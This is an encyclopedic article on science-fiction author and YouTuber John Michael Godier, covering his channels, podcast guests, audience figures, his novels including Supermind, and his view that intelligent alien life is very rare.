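# John Michael Godier: novels, YouTube channels, and views on alien life and AI

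## Godier's career, his two YouTube channels and the Event Horizon podcast

John Michael Godier is an American science fiction author who makes documentary videos about space, future technology and the possibility of alien life. He has two YouTube channels. The one under his own name carries short documentaries that he narrates, and the other carries his interview show, Event Horizon, which is also released as a podcast. In October 2026, the documentary channel had 494,000 subscribers and Event Horizon had 334,000.

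On both channels Godier often returns to a few ideas about alien life. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks mainly for signals or other signs of technology. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that alien civilisations are common and the lack of any evidence of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" in 1950, but according to Sentient Developments' *fermi paradox back with vengeance* (2007) few people took the puzzle seriously until Michael Hart revived it in 1975. Frank Tipler strengthened it in 1980 by calculating that self-replicating probes, at the speeds of existing spacecraft, could fill the galaxy in under 300 million years. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print 27 years after Fermi's question, and Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015) reports that the SETI researcher Robert Gray proposed removing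 Fermi's name from it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the Great Filter, a step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation that almost nothing gets past. Humanity may already have passed it, or may still have it ahead.

### From novels to video

Godier was a novelist before he started his YouTube channels. Chalin and Harris published *The Salvagers* and its companion *Rescue at Io* in 2013. According to the author profile in AbeBooks' *John Michael Godier*, his taste comes from reading Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein as a child. He opened the essay channel's account on 7 February 2016, according to *John Michael Godier YouTube Channel Stats*, a page from vidIQ, which sells analytics to video makers. A third novel, *Supermind*, came out in 2017.

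Fraser Cain, who publishes the astronomy news site Universe Today, had Godier as the guest on a live question-and-answer session, released on 7 May 2018 as *Open Space 4*. By 19 June, Godier had a second YouTube account, Event Horizon, according to vidIQ's *Event Horizon YouTube Channel Stats*.

Both dates are when the accounts were opened, which can be well before the first video. Event Horizon was running by mid-2019, when Godier and Cain debated the Fermi paradox on it, according to Universe Today. Godier gives no reason, on his channel pages or in the published notes to his interviews, for starting either channel.

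Space Junk's *Educating Millions with John Michael Godier* (2019), an astronomy podcast episode, described Event Horizon as a collaboration with a new topic every Thursday. A reply from the show's Bluesky account in April 2025 was signed "Ross", so somebody besides Godier was still working on it. The ten latest episodes in Social Discovery's *Event Horizon*, a listing that runs to 4 June 2026, still came out on Thursdays.

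Large news organisations have rarely covered Godier. One exception is the BBC's *Stuck inside?*, a list of cultural recommendations from November 2020, during England's second lockdown. The presenter DJ Friction recommended the videos of Godier and Isaac Arthur, another futurist on YouTube, as escapism that still relied on real physics. Most interviews with Godier come from small podcasts. Magnus Champlin's interview, *John Michael Godier* (2025), ran so late into the night that Champlin had to split the recording. He put his listeners' questions into the second half, Mind of Magnus' *John Michael Godier* (2025).

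### Essays and interviews

Tyler Gleckler, in *John Michael Godier*, an episode of his podcast Wiser Tomorrow, called the two channels complementary, with documentary-style videos on one and long discussions with specialists on the other. In July 2025 the essay channel had 624 videos averaging about 13 minutes, or roughly 140 hours in total. Event Horizon, the younger channel, had 376 videos averaging 57 minutes in November 2024, or about 357 hours.

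Godier promises "weekly documentary videos released randomly" on *John Michael Godier's Channel*, with extra ones when there is news from space science. He averaged about five videos every four weeks from when the account opened to July 2025. The subjects range from events inside the solar system to, in Friction's example, what the universe will look like a trillion years from now.

Event Horizon episodes have a more complex structure. The 73-minute episode of 20 December 2021, with the astrobiologist Janusz Petkowski, opens with 43 seconds of introduction and half a minute on his career. It then presents the main claim, that ammonia in the clouds of Venus could explain several odd measurements and make the clouds habitable. Godier and Petkowski first discuss the planet's history, then turn to the ammonia chemistry after 18 minutes and oxygen after 29. They spend the last half hour on how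 life could evolve, survive and alter its surroundings there. The notes link to four research papers, so listeners can check Petkowski's account against the published work.

Godier also calls the show "narrative driven". In his notes for an interview with the cosmologist Neil Turok, for example, he opens with a short history of the Big Bang in the style of his essay channel before he introduces Turok. The history runs from Georges Lemaître's first proposal through Edwin Hubble's observations to the afterglow that astronomers still detect, and stops where direct observation fails. The show's credits name four ambient musicians or labels (Stellardrone, Miguel Johnson, Lee Rosevere and Aerium Ambient), and much of the footage comes from NASA and the European space and astronomy agencies.

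The interviews have grown longer, averaging 1 hour 11 minutes over the twelve months that Social Discovery measured. The channel released a new video every 11 days in that period, compared with slightly more than one a week between June 2018 and November 2024.

### The podcast and the money

Godier's podcast shares its name with his interview show, Event Horizon, but includes both interviews and video essays, according to its description in the Podnews directory entry *John Michael Godier's Event Horizon*. Some episodes are neither, such as a three-hour compilation of space facts for people who want to fall asleep, which comes with links to eleven of his earlier videos.

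Audible listed eight episodes between 6 and 13 January 2026, far above the show's normal pace. Several look like reissues of old interviews, so the dates in the feed may not show when an episode was recorded. In one, the astronomer Angelos Tsiaras presents a discovery he published in 2019 as new. In another, George Dvorsky, a writer for the technology site Gizmodo, defends a 2019 article on why people will never colonise Mars. Some of these episodes last under 20 minutes. If they do date from the show's first years, Godier's early interviews were much shorter than his current ones.

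Paying subscribers to *John Michael Godier's Event Horizon* get early episodes without advertisements, the full archive, bonus episodes, audiobooks and sleep tracks. They also get The Accretion Disc, a separate programme presented by Eryn Knight. (An accretion disc is the ring of hot gas that spirals into a black hole, just outside the event horizon.) The subscription offer also credits Knight as the voice of A.N.N.A., without explaining the initials or the part. It credits no other regular performer.

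The subscription is one of several sources of income. Each channel has its own page on Patreon, where followers pledge regular payments to creators. Event Horizon also sells YouTube memberships, runs a book club with Amazon affiliate links, and has had sponsors such as the website builder Squarespace and the domain seller Porkbun.

Godier's income from the channels and podcast is not public. vidIQ estimated that the essay channel earned between $7,000 and $20,900 a month in mid-2025, and that Event Horizon earned between $3,600 and $10,700 a month in late 2024. These ranges are weaker evidence than they look, because the daily figures behind them work out to $5 to $15 per thousand views on both channels, which means vidIQ only multiplied the view count by a standard rate. The estimates exclude Patreon pledges, podcast subscriptions and sponsorships.

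### Audience

Wikipedia's *John Michael Godier* gives subscriber counts for both channels from October 2025 and October 2026. vidIQ has an earlier count for each, from 21 November 2024 for Event Horizon and 1 July 2025 for the essay channel.

| | Essay channel | Event Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier vidIQ count | 465,000 (July 2025) | 310,000 (November 2024) |
| October 2025 | 481,000 | 325,000 |
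| October 2026 | 494,000 | 334,000 |
| Average monthly gain, vidIQ count to October 2025 | about 5,300 | about 1,400 |
| Average monthly gain, October 2025 to October 2026 | about 1,100 | 750 |

Both channels are still growing, but the essay channel's monthly gain has fallen by about four fifths and Event Horizon's by nearly half. YouTube rounds public counts of this size to roughly the nearest thousand. That could shift the monthly average by at most 100 over a year and by a few hundred over the essay channel's first three months, which is too little to explain either drop.

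Subscriber growth seems to have slowed at different times on the two channels. The essay channel gained about 4,000 subscribers in June 2025, according to vidIQ's daily record, and grew at least as fast from July to October, so its slowdown came later. Event Horizon was adding about 3,000 a month in the autumn of 2024, then averaged about 1,400 a month until October 2025, and has slowed again since. Its longer gaps between episodes may be part of the reason, though the figures don't prove it.

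Subscriber counts are a loose measure of viewing, since many people subscribe and never return. The essay channel drew 1.4 million views in the 30 days to 1 July 2025. Event Horizon drew about 718,000 in the 30 days to 21 November 2024, which is respectable for hour-long interviews with working scientists. Its audience was two thirds the size of the essay channel's, and its episodes were four times as long.

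### The guests

Most of the podcast's guests are physicists, astronomers or planetary scientists. The two best known are Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, and James Green, a former chief scientist of NASA. Wikipedia mentions their episodes but gives no dates. In early 2024 Godier spoke to Linda Spilker, project scientist of the Voyager mission, while engineers were trying to repair Voyager 1, and to Nour Raouafi, project scientist of the Parker Solar Probe. More recent guests include the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson on black holes (9 April 2026) and Mitch Begelman on a strange find in the early universe (21 May 2026). A few guests come from other fields. In 2023 Ben Bacon, a furniture conservator and amateur archaeologist, explained his theory that marks in Ice Age caves record the months in which animals bred or migrated.

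The show is at its best when Godier follows one question through several research teams, as he has with K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star. Tsiaras came on to report water vapour in its atmosphere. In 2023 Nikku Madhusudhan described his team's detection of methane and carbon dioxide, which he took as a hint that an ocean covers the planet. On 1 May 2025, Luis Welbanks and Matt Nixon discussed their paper on how hard it is to identify gases at such a distance, so regular listeners would have heard both the claim and the reasons for doubting it from the researchers themselves.

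SETI researchers form a second group of guests. John Gertz, who appeared in early 2024, has chaired the SETI Institute's board for three terms. He argues that aliens with a long message would do better to send a probe to the solar system than to beam signals from home. A probe would need less energy, could wait for a species able to read it even after its makers had died out, and would not require them to trust whoever received it. James Benford has made a related case for looking for "lurkers", alien devices that may be watching Earth from nearby orbits. Other guests include Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute and Vishal Gajjar of Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million search programme, both in 2023. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, appeared on 7 May 2026 to discuss probes and the Fermi paradox.

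Godier's guests also include other presenters. Cain has appeared in at least five episodes besides the 2019 debate, including a two-part conversation that he reissued on his own podcast as Universe Today's *Are We Alone in The Universe?* (2023). Isaac Arthur has appeared in at least two, one on intelligent life that stays hidden and one on the most unsettling ideas in science and science fiction. David Kipping, an astronomer who has a YouTube channel called Cool Worlds, has also appeared in at least two. These exchanges presumably help all the presenters' audiences grow, though they also mean that the same few people discuss the same puzzles on each other's programmes.

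The remaining guests make claims that most of their colleagues reject or that nobody outside government can check. Of the fifty items that Godier's podcast page lists from early 2023 to May 2024, fourteen deal with UFOs (officially UAP, for unidentified anomalous phenomena), unexplained objects in orbit or possible alien debris. In 2023 a congressional committee heard witnesses who spoke of recovered non-human craft, and NASA published its own UAP study. Godier twice interviewed Representative Tim Burchett, one of the questioners at the hearing. The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra went through the testimony from a scientific point of view, and Godier also interviewed David Spergel, who had chaired the NASA study.

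Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist, is the most prominent guest of this kind and one of the most regular, with three episodes in 2023 and another on 4 June 2026. He and Amir Siraj, who has also appeared at least three times, argue that a meteor that fell into the Pacific in 2014 came from outside the solar system. In 2023 their expedition dredged tiny metal spheres from the sea floor, and Loeb told Godier that these might be pieces of alien technology. The main objection is that the argument for an interstellar origin relies on speed measurements from US government sensors whose margins of error are not public. If the sensors moderately overestimated the speed, an ordinary meteor would look interstellar. Astronomers still do not count the meteor as a confirmed interstellar object, and when the comet 3I/ATLAS arrived in July 2025, Event Horizon called it "only the third confirmed visitor from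 another star", a count that excludes the 2014 meteor.

Godier scrutinized this claim less than the one about K2-18b. His three 2023 episodes on the meteor all feature members of the expedition. Steven Desch, a planetary scientist who has published criticism of their findings, was also a guest that year, but the notes to his episode mention only early solar system chemistry and the dwarf planet Haumea.

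Garry Nolan and Peter Skafish, who founded the Sol Foundation to promote research and policy on "non-human intelligence", appeared on Event Horizon in about May 2024 to argue that this work is urgent. Their premise is disputed, and no public evidence establishes that such intelligence exists. The two-hour interview with Tim Phillips, a former deputy director of the Pentagon's UAP office, in July 2025 had more to offer a sceptical listener, because Phillips could speak about things he had dealt with himself. He attributed "Yankee Blue", a supposed secret programme that was reportedly a fake, to the Air Force. He also described a document of unclear origin that set out a plan for contact with alien beings. Within a day, a writer on Bluesky had asked the office's former director, Sean Kirkpatrick, to comment on Phillips's remarks.

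## The Salvagers, Rescue at Io and Supermind

The author profile from Godier's first book calls him an optimist who thinks great things lie ahead. It says his novels focus on characters, plain prose and up-to-date science, and avoid both the "cookie cutter dystopia" and the evil human empire that oppresses aliens. Booksellers reused it four years later for *Supermind*, a much darker book.

### The Salvagers

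Godier's *The Salvagers* (2013) is a space adventure set about 400 years from now. Its narrator, Camden Hunter, captains the salvage ship Amaranth Sun. He and his crew find the Cape Hatteras, a mining vessel that vanished 200 years earlier with a fortune in gold and became the most famous wreck in history. Hunter first worries that claim jumpers will come from all over the solar system for a share. But the government, which once owned the Cape Hatteras, wants it back, and a secret aboard could threaten Earth and even the universe.

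Godier uses each chapter heading to reveal a little more of what happened two centuries earlier, while Hunter works it out for himself. The writer John Siers thought this kept up the suspense, but another reader, Robert Walsh, found the flashbacks jarring.

The real science is clearest in how people travel. Trips between planets and moons take weeks or months, messages travel no faster than light, and the plot stays inside the solar system. A reader who reviewed the book in 2022 liked this restraint because slow ships and a hostile environment raise the stakes. Godier is more speculative about dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect in galaxies, and about an alien "shadow universe" that overlaps our own. Another reader, Michael Bacon, felt that even the improbable events rested on sound physics. That is generous, because although physicists think dark matter may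 barely interact with ordinary matter except through gravity, they have no evidence that anything lives in it.

*The Salvagers* also avoids the evil empire. Hunter's opponents are pirates, warships and officials with something to hide, and readers describe the book as light-hearted and old-fashioned. It does less well on characters, the first aim in the profile. Several readers found the crew underdeveloped or the dialogue stiff, although a few liked the leads.

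The book-review site Goodreads lists the novel's Kindle and paperback editions separately. Together they have 132 ratings, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. Siers reviewed the novel in July 2013 and another reader did so in January 2014, and both enjoyed it. The essay channel did not exist yet, so neither could have found the book through it.

### Rescue at Io and the publishing record

*Rescue at Io* came out six weeks after the first edition of *The Salvagers*. Two lieutenants, Lazarus Grenville and Daniel Thompson, try to save the survivors of a crashed freighter on Io, a moon of Jupiter, and crash there themselves. They have to stay alive and complete the rescue while something else waits in the sulphur dust. The setting suits Godier's interest in real science. Jupiter's gravity constantly flexes Io, producing heat that drives hundreds of volcanoes.

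Open Library lists *Rescue at Io* (2013) as number 0 in the Salvagers series, which usually means a prequel. A volunteer added that number in 2022, so it may not be Godier's own. The plot summary mentions neither Hunter nor the Cape Hatteras, and readers can presumably start with either book.

| Book | Edition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *The Salvagers* | Kindle | 15 May 2013 |
| *Rescue at Io* | Smashwords e-book | 25 June 2013 |
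| *The Salvagers* | Paperback and Smashwords e-book | 29 October 2013 |
| *Supermind* | Paperback | 18 June 2017 |
| *Supermind* | Kindle | 1 September 2017 |

Smashwords distributes e-books for independent authors and small presses, so it isn't a rival publisher. The bookseller Blackwell's (2017) lists Chalin and Harris as both publisher and imprint of *Supermind*. The press seems tiny, since the ISBNs of *The Salvagers* and *Supermind* are numbers 0 and 2 in a block of only ten, though the books came out four years apart. Bacon presumed that *The Salvagers* was self-published, and the numbering is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

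Godier does not appear to have published any fiction since 2017. Goodreads lists three books by him, and readers were still asking for a sequel to *The Salvagers* in May 2024.

### Supermind

Godier's *Supermind* (2017) is set in a nearer future, where robots do the work, implants make people smarter and saner, and microscopic machines keep them young and healthy. Many people are bored, and society is in upheaval.

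The scientist Greg Corbin believes he is near the peak of his career. With the help of a "living supercomputer", he plans to simulate the universe so accurately that he can look up anything in humanity's past, present or future. Then his life falls apart, and he has to make a decision that will determine the fate of someone he loves.

Before that, a governing body called the Council stops Greg's project after Joel brings it his concerns about the work. Joel fears an "emergence", the appearance of a mind that nobody had set out to create. In a chapter called "Greg and Joel", the two argue, and Greg expects to lose years of work, perhaps all of it.

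Greg's best argument is that Joel has admitted there may never have been any danger. Joel replies that they can't take such risks, and that Greg brought the decision on himself by going too far. Joel wants evidence that the simulation is safe before Greg continues, whereas Greg thinks no one should stop him without evidence of danger. Joel doesn't oppose the simulation altogether, since he tells Greg to do it responsibly next time.

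Joel also has ethical objections, separate from safety, which he does not explain in that exchange. The plan suggests one, since a perfect simulation of human history would include every person who ever suffered, and the copies would suffer too if they were conscious. That would be a reason to stop the project even if the computer endangered no one outside it.

Joel mentions that Q.A.D.I.R., an artificial mind, supported him, "or at least I think he did". His uncertainty weakens his case, because if the Council is relying on a machine's advice about how dangerous machines are, someone should be sure what that advice was.

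Much of the later story concerns an AI that tries to understand human feelings. It asks a human, "Would you kill in the name of Love?", and the human answers that love is the ultimate manifestation of the universe. Alexey Bozhko, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in January 2024, found these conversations trite. He thought the question was unnecessary because such a powerful AI could study all of history and predict what people do for love. But the AI might have good reason to ask, since it could predict every murder committed for love without knowing what love feels like.

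The human's answer may not be the novel's conclusion either. A reader who reviewed the book in February 2024 concluded instead that consciousness ranks above love because it is the universe aware of itself. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized a similar idea in his television series *Cosmos*.

### A computer that contains itself

Bozhko's main complaint is about logic. The computer in *Supermind* is no larger than a building, yet it simulates the entire universe without error, from the Big Bang onwards, and gets through 14 billion years in a matter of weeks. Bozhko argues that such a machine is impossible, and the argument goes like this:

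1. A perfect simulation of the universe includes everything in it, so it includes Greg's computer.
2. When the simulated history reaches the day on which Greg starts his simulation, the simulated computer starts one too.
3. That second simulation contains a third computer, which starts another simulation, and so on without end.
4. Each computer runs far faster than the one outside it, so the speeds rise towards infinity.

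The numbers quickly become absurd. If "a matter of weeks" means four, the first simulation runs about 180 billion times faster than real time. The simulated computer would then finish its own four-week run in about 13 millionths of a second by Greg's clock, and the next one would be 180 billion times faster again. The inner computers have no hardware of their own, so the real machine has to do all their work as well as its own, without end.

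Greg could avoid the loop by stopping the simulation just before the day his computer starts. He would still have nearly all of history, but he wants the future as well. He could also simulate only the parts he plans to look at, or leave out fine detail, but then he would lose the perfect accuracy the story depends on.

The computer is also too small to keep track of every atom in the universe separately, because the building that houses it contains far fewer atoms. One reader describes the machine as a quantum computer, which could simulate some physical processes much faster than an ordinary one. But it would still need far more components than would fit in a building and have to simulate itself.

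Looking into the future creates another problem, which Bozhko does not raise. If Greg sees that he will drink coffee tomorrow and decides to drink tea instead, the forecast is wrong. A correct forecast would have to account for how Greg reacts to it, and if he always does the opposite of what he reads, no forecast he reads can be right.

Bozhko found no answer in the novel, where the characters do little more than think about watching the crucifixion of Jesus or visiting a planet or two. None of the other 16 Goodreads reviews mentions the problem. An impossible computer matters more here than in much other good science fiction, because the whole plot depends on it and booksellers class *Supermind* as hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science. Trevor Williams, another reader, was satisfied with the technical detail and thought Godier gave just enough context to suggest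 how things worked.

### What readers thought of Supermind

*Supermind* has 145 ratings on Goodreads and an average of 4.1 stars, the same average as *The Salvagers*. Just over three quarters of the ratings are four or five stars, and about a tenth are one or two.

Admirers and critics largely agree that the best parts are short passages, almost separate stories, about dying stars, the evolution of the universe, moments in Earth's history and scientists who search for alien life. Bozhko called them beautiful but estimated that they make up around 5% of the book, which would be about 16 of its 314 pages. In July 2025, a reader who disliked the novel as a whole also praised them as far better written than the main story. The passages cover the same subjects as Godier's video essays, which may be why he writes them so well.

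The dialogue gets the harshest criticism. The July 2025 reader complained that characters constantly say each other's names, and quoted six speeches from the argument between Greg and Joel, five of which include the other man's name. The same reader found the opening chapters full of explanations the characters would not need. Others complained about grammatical errors, bland characters, too many side stories or a weak ending. But Philroy Hinds ranked *Supermind* among his five favourite science fiction novels, alongside Asimov's *The End of Eternity*.

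The ratings don't come from a neutral sample. Seven of the 17 reviewers mention Godier's videos or channel, and others may also have found his books that way. The July 2025 reader suspected that many of the glowing reviews came from fans who had not read the book, but this can't be verified. Three of the seven who mention the videos wrote largely critical reviews, including Bozhko, who had hoped for a novel more like the videos.

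No professional critic appears to have reviewed any of the three books. Isaac Arthur's website listed *Supermind* as a recommended book in February 2019, but the listing has only the publisher's description. Arthur has been a guest on Godier's Event Horizon.

### How Supermind ends (spoilers)

A reader who reviewed the novel in January 2024 wrote that the AI becomes human because it wants to die, and that the Council turns out to have been in control and erasing people's memories. Both developments baffled the reader, who was still unsure what had happened a day after finishing the book.

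The AI's choice fits the rest of *Supermind*, because people in the story use technology to stay young while the most powerful machine they have made gives up its power so that it can die. In Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), a robot accepts death so that the world will recognise him as human. Godier reverses this motive, since his AI becomes human in order to die.

The revelation about the Council changes the earlier argument, because the people with the power to stop a dangerous experiment were themselves dangerous. Joel had trusted them to act prudently, and he may still have been right about the risk. A secret council that erases memories is also close to the stock dystopia rejected in Godier's profile. Several readers finished the novel more worried than hopeful. One praised it for showing the dangers of relying on AI, and another vowed never to get a brain implant.

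## Why Godier thinks we see no alien civilisations

Godier thinks that intelligent life exists elsewhere but is too rare for us ever to find. He argued this in 2019, when he and Fraser Cain debated the Fermi paradox on Event Horizon. In an email to Universe Today, he said it hadn't been much of a debate, since Cain thinks intelligent life probably doesn't exist anywhere else, while he himself "merely" believes "it's so rare that we'll never see it."

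Cain's argument depends on self-replicating probes, often called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself. A probe would fly to a star, mine the local rock and build more probes to send to other stars. In the summary given by Ball (2026) in *Life in the Universe*, life inevitably becomes intelligent, intelligent species eventually send out such probes, and the probes spread throughout the galaxy within about 10 million years. By this reasoning, there is no other life because we see no probes.

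At a tenth of the speed of light, probes could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), and Michael Hart set the upper limit at 2 million. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so an older civilisation would have had time to do this many times over. The argument's weak point is the claim that life inevitably becomes intelligent, which Godier doesn't accept.

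### The 2019 debate

Skylias, a science communicator and computer scientist, moderated the debate in late June 2019. The recording in Universe Today's *Fermi Paradox* (2019) lasts 38 minutes, too short to cover all 75 solutions to the paradox that Godier said he knew of.

Many of the solutions are versions of the Great Filter. One places it between simple and complex life. Life appeared on Earth within about 500 million years of the planet's formation, then stayed single-celled for more than 3 billion years, so complex life may be difficult to evolve. Godier said he didn't mind this answer, because it leaves a universe "teeming with life" in which intelligence "occasionally occurs". But Earth's timetable is weak evidence. Observers can only evolve on a planet where every necessary step happened in time, so they would see a history like ours however unlikely those steps were.

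Cain pointed out that the filter could also lie in our future, as something that stopped every earlier civilisation from exploring space. A technological species might wreck its own climate, or somebody else might destroy it, for instance with berserker probes. These are machines, named after the ones in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction, that hunt down and kill living things.

Godier tentatively suggested that settling other worlds could be fatal. His example was Mars, which may once have had life. If its other organisms died out as the planet became hostile, viruses might have survived and become less specialised, until they could infect anything that came along. Settlers might then catch a virus that kills everyone it infects and carry it home, a scenario Cain called a "planet bomb".

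Biology makes a universal killer virus unlikely. A virus can reproduce only inside a living cell, so it could not evolve on a dead planet. It also relies on the cell to read its genes, and human cells probably could not read the genes of a virus from an unrelated form of life. Life on Mars and Earth might share an ancestor, because meteorites travel between the two planets, but that would not explain why we see no civilisations around other stars.

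Skylias asked whether species might hold themselves back. Godier and Cain agreed that humans have, by spending trillions on nuclear missiles and other weapons instead of spaceflight. Skylias also suggested that we may not know what to look for, though some signs should be visible whatever the aliens are like. A structure that captures much of a star's energy has to give off waste heat, and infrared telescopes have found no clear case of such a structure.

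Before the debate, Godier had also given Cain an argument that Cain admitted he could not counter. The oldest light we can see comes from regions that are now 46 billion light years away, and nobody knows whether space goes on for ever beyond them. If it does, anything that can happen by chance should happen somewhere, including another civilisation and even an exact copy of Earth.

This matters less than Cain's concession suggests. The argument assumes that matter beyond our view is as varied as matter here, which nobody can check. Even if it is, the other civilisations could all be too far away for their light ever to reach us. An infinite universe would make Godier right that aliens exist, but it wouldn't explain why we see none nearby.

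Godier also raised the possibility that we live in a simulation created by a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms when particles happen to fall into the right arrangement. This is extremely improbable at any given moment, but given infinite time it would eventually happen. Godier imagined "a giant supercomputer appearing from nowhere" that finds the universe dead and pointless, and so creates an "ancestor simulation", a simulated universe with people like us in it. We might see no aliens because the computer had not made any. The idea undermines itself, because people inside a simulation would have little reason to trust what they know about physics, including the physics that makes Boltzmann brains seem possible.

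### Two tests for a filter

Universe Today's written account, *Fraser and John Michael Godier Debate the Fermi Paradox*, ends with several unresolved problems. Two of them can be used to test any proposed filter.

A filter has to stop virtually every civilisation. If a million arose in our galaxy and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 would still get through. The science fiction author David Brin calls the underlying idea the principle of non-exclusiveness. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*, alien species will not all behave alike, and only one needs to send out self-replicating probes for them to reach every star.

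A filter also has to stop civilisations that foresee it. Humans can already imagine most of the proposed disasters, so other species presumably could too, and some would take precautions. Our record on climate change shows that foresight does not guarantee escape, but among a million civilisations some should escape. Cain seems to accept this, since he says in OPT's *The Fermi Paradox and The Great Filter with Fraser Cain* that the filter is "most likely something we are incapable of preventing".

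| Proposed filter | Stops virtually everyone? | Works on those who foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex life rarely evolves | Yes, if the step is unlikely enough | Yes, since nobody exists yet to foresee it |
| Civilisations ruin their own planets | No, some would avoid it | No |
| Berserker probes | Yes, if they cover the whole galaxy | Yes, if they are much more advanced than their victims |
| Lethal viruses on new worlds | No, robots can't catch them | No, explorers could test for viruses before landing |
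| Species neglect spaceflight | No, it takes only one exception | No |

Only the rarity of complex life and the berserker probes pass both tests. But Earth has had animals for more than 500 million years and nothing has come to destroy them, which counts against berserkers. Somebody must also have built the probes, so at least one civilisation got past every other filter. That leaves the rarity of complex life, which is close to Godier's own answer. The tests don't apply to the infinite universe or the simulation, which are not filters.

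### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake devised his equation in 1961 to estimate how many detectable civilisations exist in the galaxy at one time. It multiplies seven factors:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form each year.
- fp is the share of stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of habitable planets for each of those stars.
- fl is the share of habitable planets on which life appears.
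- fi is the share of living planets that produce intelligence.
- fc is the share of intelligent species that give off detectable signals.
- L is the number of years for which they do so.

Neither man thought it could settle the question. Godier called it "forever an exercise in banging your head against a brick wall", because we don't know enough of the numbers. Cain said it "provides no value to answering this question", though he found the factors exciting to study.

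Suppose, for illustration, that one habitable planet forms in the galaxy each year, life, intelligence and signals always follow, and each civilisation stays detectable for 10,000 years. The Drake equation then gives 10,000 civilisations, roughly the number early SETI optimists hoped for. If only one living planet in a million produces intelligence, the result falls to 0.01, or one civilisation per hundred galaxies. No observation yet rules out either assumption about how often intelligence arises.

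Even one in a million may not be rare enough for Godier's argument. A galaxy with those numbers produces a civilisation every million years. It has a 1% chance of containing one at any given moment, but over 10 billion years it has produced 10,000, and any of them could have sent probes. Godier can answer Cain through rarity alone only if intelligence is so rare that most galaxies never produce it.

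He could also reply that nobody has searched thoroughly for probes. According to Centauri Dreams, Robert Freitas looked for them in the early 1980s at the Lagrange points, where an object can keep its position relative to two larger bodies with little fuel. A small, silent probe elsewhere in the solar system could easily have escaped notice.

### Very rare or absent?

Suppose, for illustration, that one galaxy in a hundred ever produces a civilisation. The observable universe contains at least 100 billion galaxies, so there would be at least a billion civilisations and Godier would be right. But the nearest would probably be tens of millions of light years away, and a search of our galaxy would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. Cain also predicts that it would find nothing, so even a perfect survey of the Milky Way could barely help us decide between the two views.

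The searches so far fit both. SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to sift radio data, narrowed its detections down to 100 worth another look. Astronomers began pointing China's FAST telescope at them in July 2025. Eric Korpela, who led SETI@home, told Supercluster that he had not heard from his Chinese colleagues, which meant there was nothing significant to report. According to EarthSky, the project's co-founder David Anderson doesn't expect a signal from aliens, but thinks the work has shown how strong a signal would have to be for the search to detect it.

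A confirmed signal would refute Cain. It would also confirm Godier's claim that other civilisations exist, but refute his claim that we would never see them. A signal from our own galaxy would count heavily against extreme rarity, since two civilisations in one galaxy at the same time would be an extraordinary coincidence if most galaxies never have any.

Finding simple alien life would be a better test. If Ball has Cain's argument right, Cain thinks life always leads to intelligence and then to probes, so the absence of probes rules out alien microbes too. Godier can accept microbes on countless planets. Finding them on Mars would be a problem for Cain but not for Godier, provided they had arisen independently rather than travelled from Earth on a meteorite.

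### Godier's view since 2019

Godier and Cain discussed the paradox again in a conversation Universe Today released in January 2023, and neither seems to have changed his mind. One chapter of Cain's interview in Universe Today's *No Aliens?!* (2025) is titled "Aliens are not real".

Godier restated his view that intelligence is "just very rare" in May 2026, when he interviewed Paul Gilster in Event Horizon's *Alien Probes, the Fermi Paradox, and What We’re Missing with Paul Gilster*. He called this a gut feeling, "completely unscientific" but based on an informed opinion. He sounded slightly more hopeful than in 2019, saying that we might find intelligence but would probably never meet it.

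His reason is that only one of Earth's many species has developed advanced technology, and only after billions of years, though he allowed that Neanderthals might have done it too. By comparison, flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and eyes evolved dozens of times, so technology does look unusual. But this evidence comes from one planet, and the first technological species may prevent a second from appearing. Gilster added that a civilisation could have existed on Earth millions of years ago and left no trace, though he thought this a remote possibility.

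Gilster thought he and Godier nearly agreed, but he explained the silence differently. He expects life in almost every solar system but guesses that the galaxy has only one to ten active civilisations, because he suspects that most are cut short by their own technology. That would put at least part of the filter ahead of us. If Godier is right that intelligence seldom evolves, we have already passed the hardest part.

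By then Godier had counted 140 possible solutions, including variations, which he took as a sign of how unconstrained the question is. In one, the galaxy's first civilisation stations probes that use an electromagnetic pulse to send later civilisations back to the Stone Age before their AI can leave the planet. This would pass both tests for a filter, but the probes would have to work for billions of years without missing a civilisation.

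He also suggested that advanced civilisations may become so efficient that they are hard to detect. That possibility weakens his argument that they are rare, because we could fail to detect them even if they were common.

### How he treats possible evidence

Godier is open to the idea that Mars has had life. In 1976 the Viking landers added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were consuming the nutrients. Gilbert Levin, who designed the experiment, and his colleague Patricia Straat believed they had found life, but most scientists attribute the gas to reactive chemicals in the soil. Godier, who says he was the last person to interview Straat before her death, called the result mysterious. He said there were about 20 other lines of evidence for past microbes, and he wants robots to investigate before people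 land.

Beyond the solar system, one of Godier's favourite cases is Przybylski's Star, which also came up in his July 2025 interview with Magnus Champlin. Astronomers have reported technetium in its light, and possibly plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. Most of these decay quickly compared with the age of a star, so something would have to replenish them. Godier told Gilster that the detection might be wrong, because nobody knows precisely what such elements look like in a star's spectrum. If it is right, he said, the cause is either an alien civilisation or an unknown nuclear process, and he complained that astronomers had barely followed it up in almost ten years. His complaint is consistent with his belief that alien civilisations are rare, since the research would be worthwhile even if the cause turned out to be natural.

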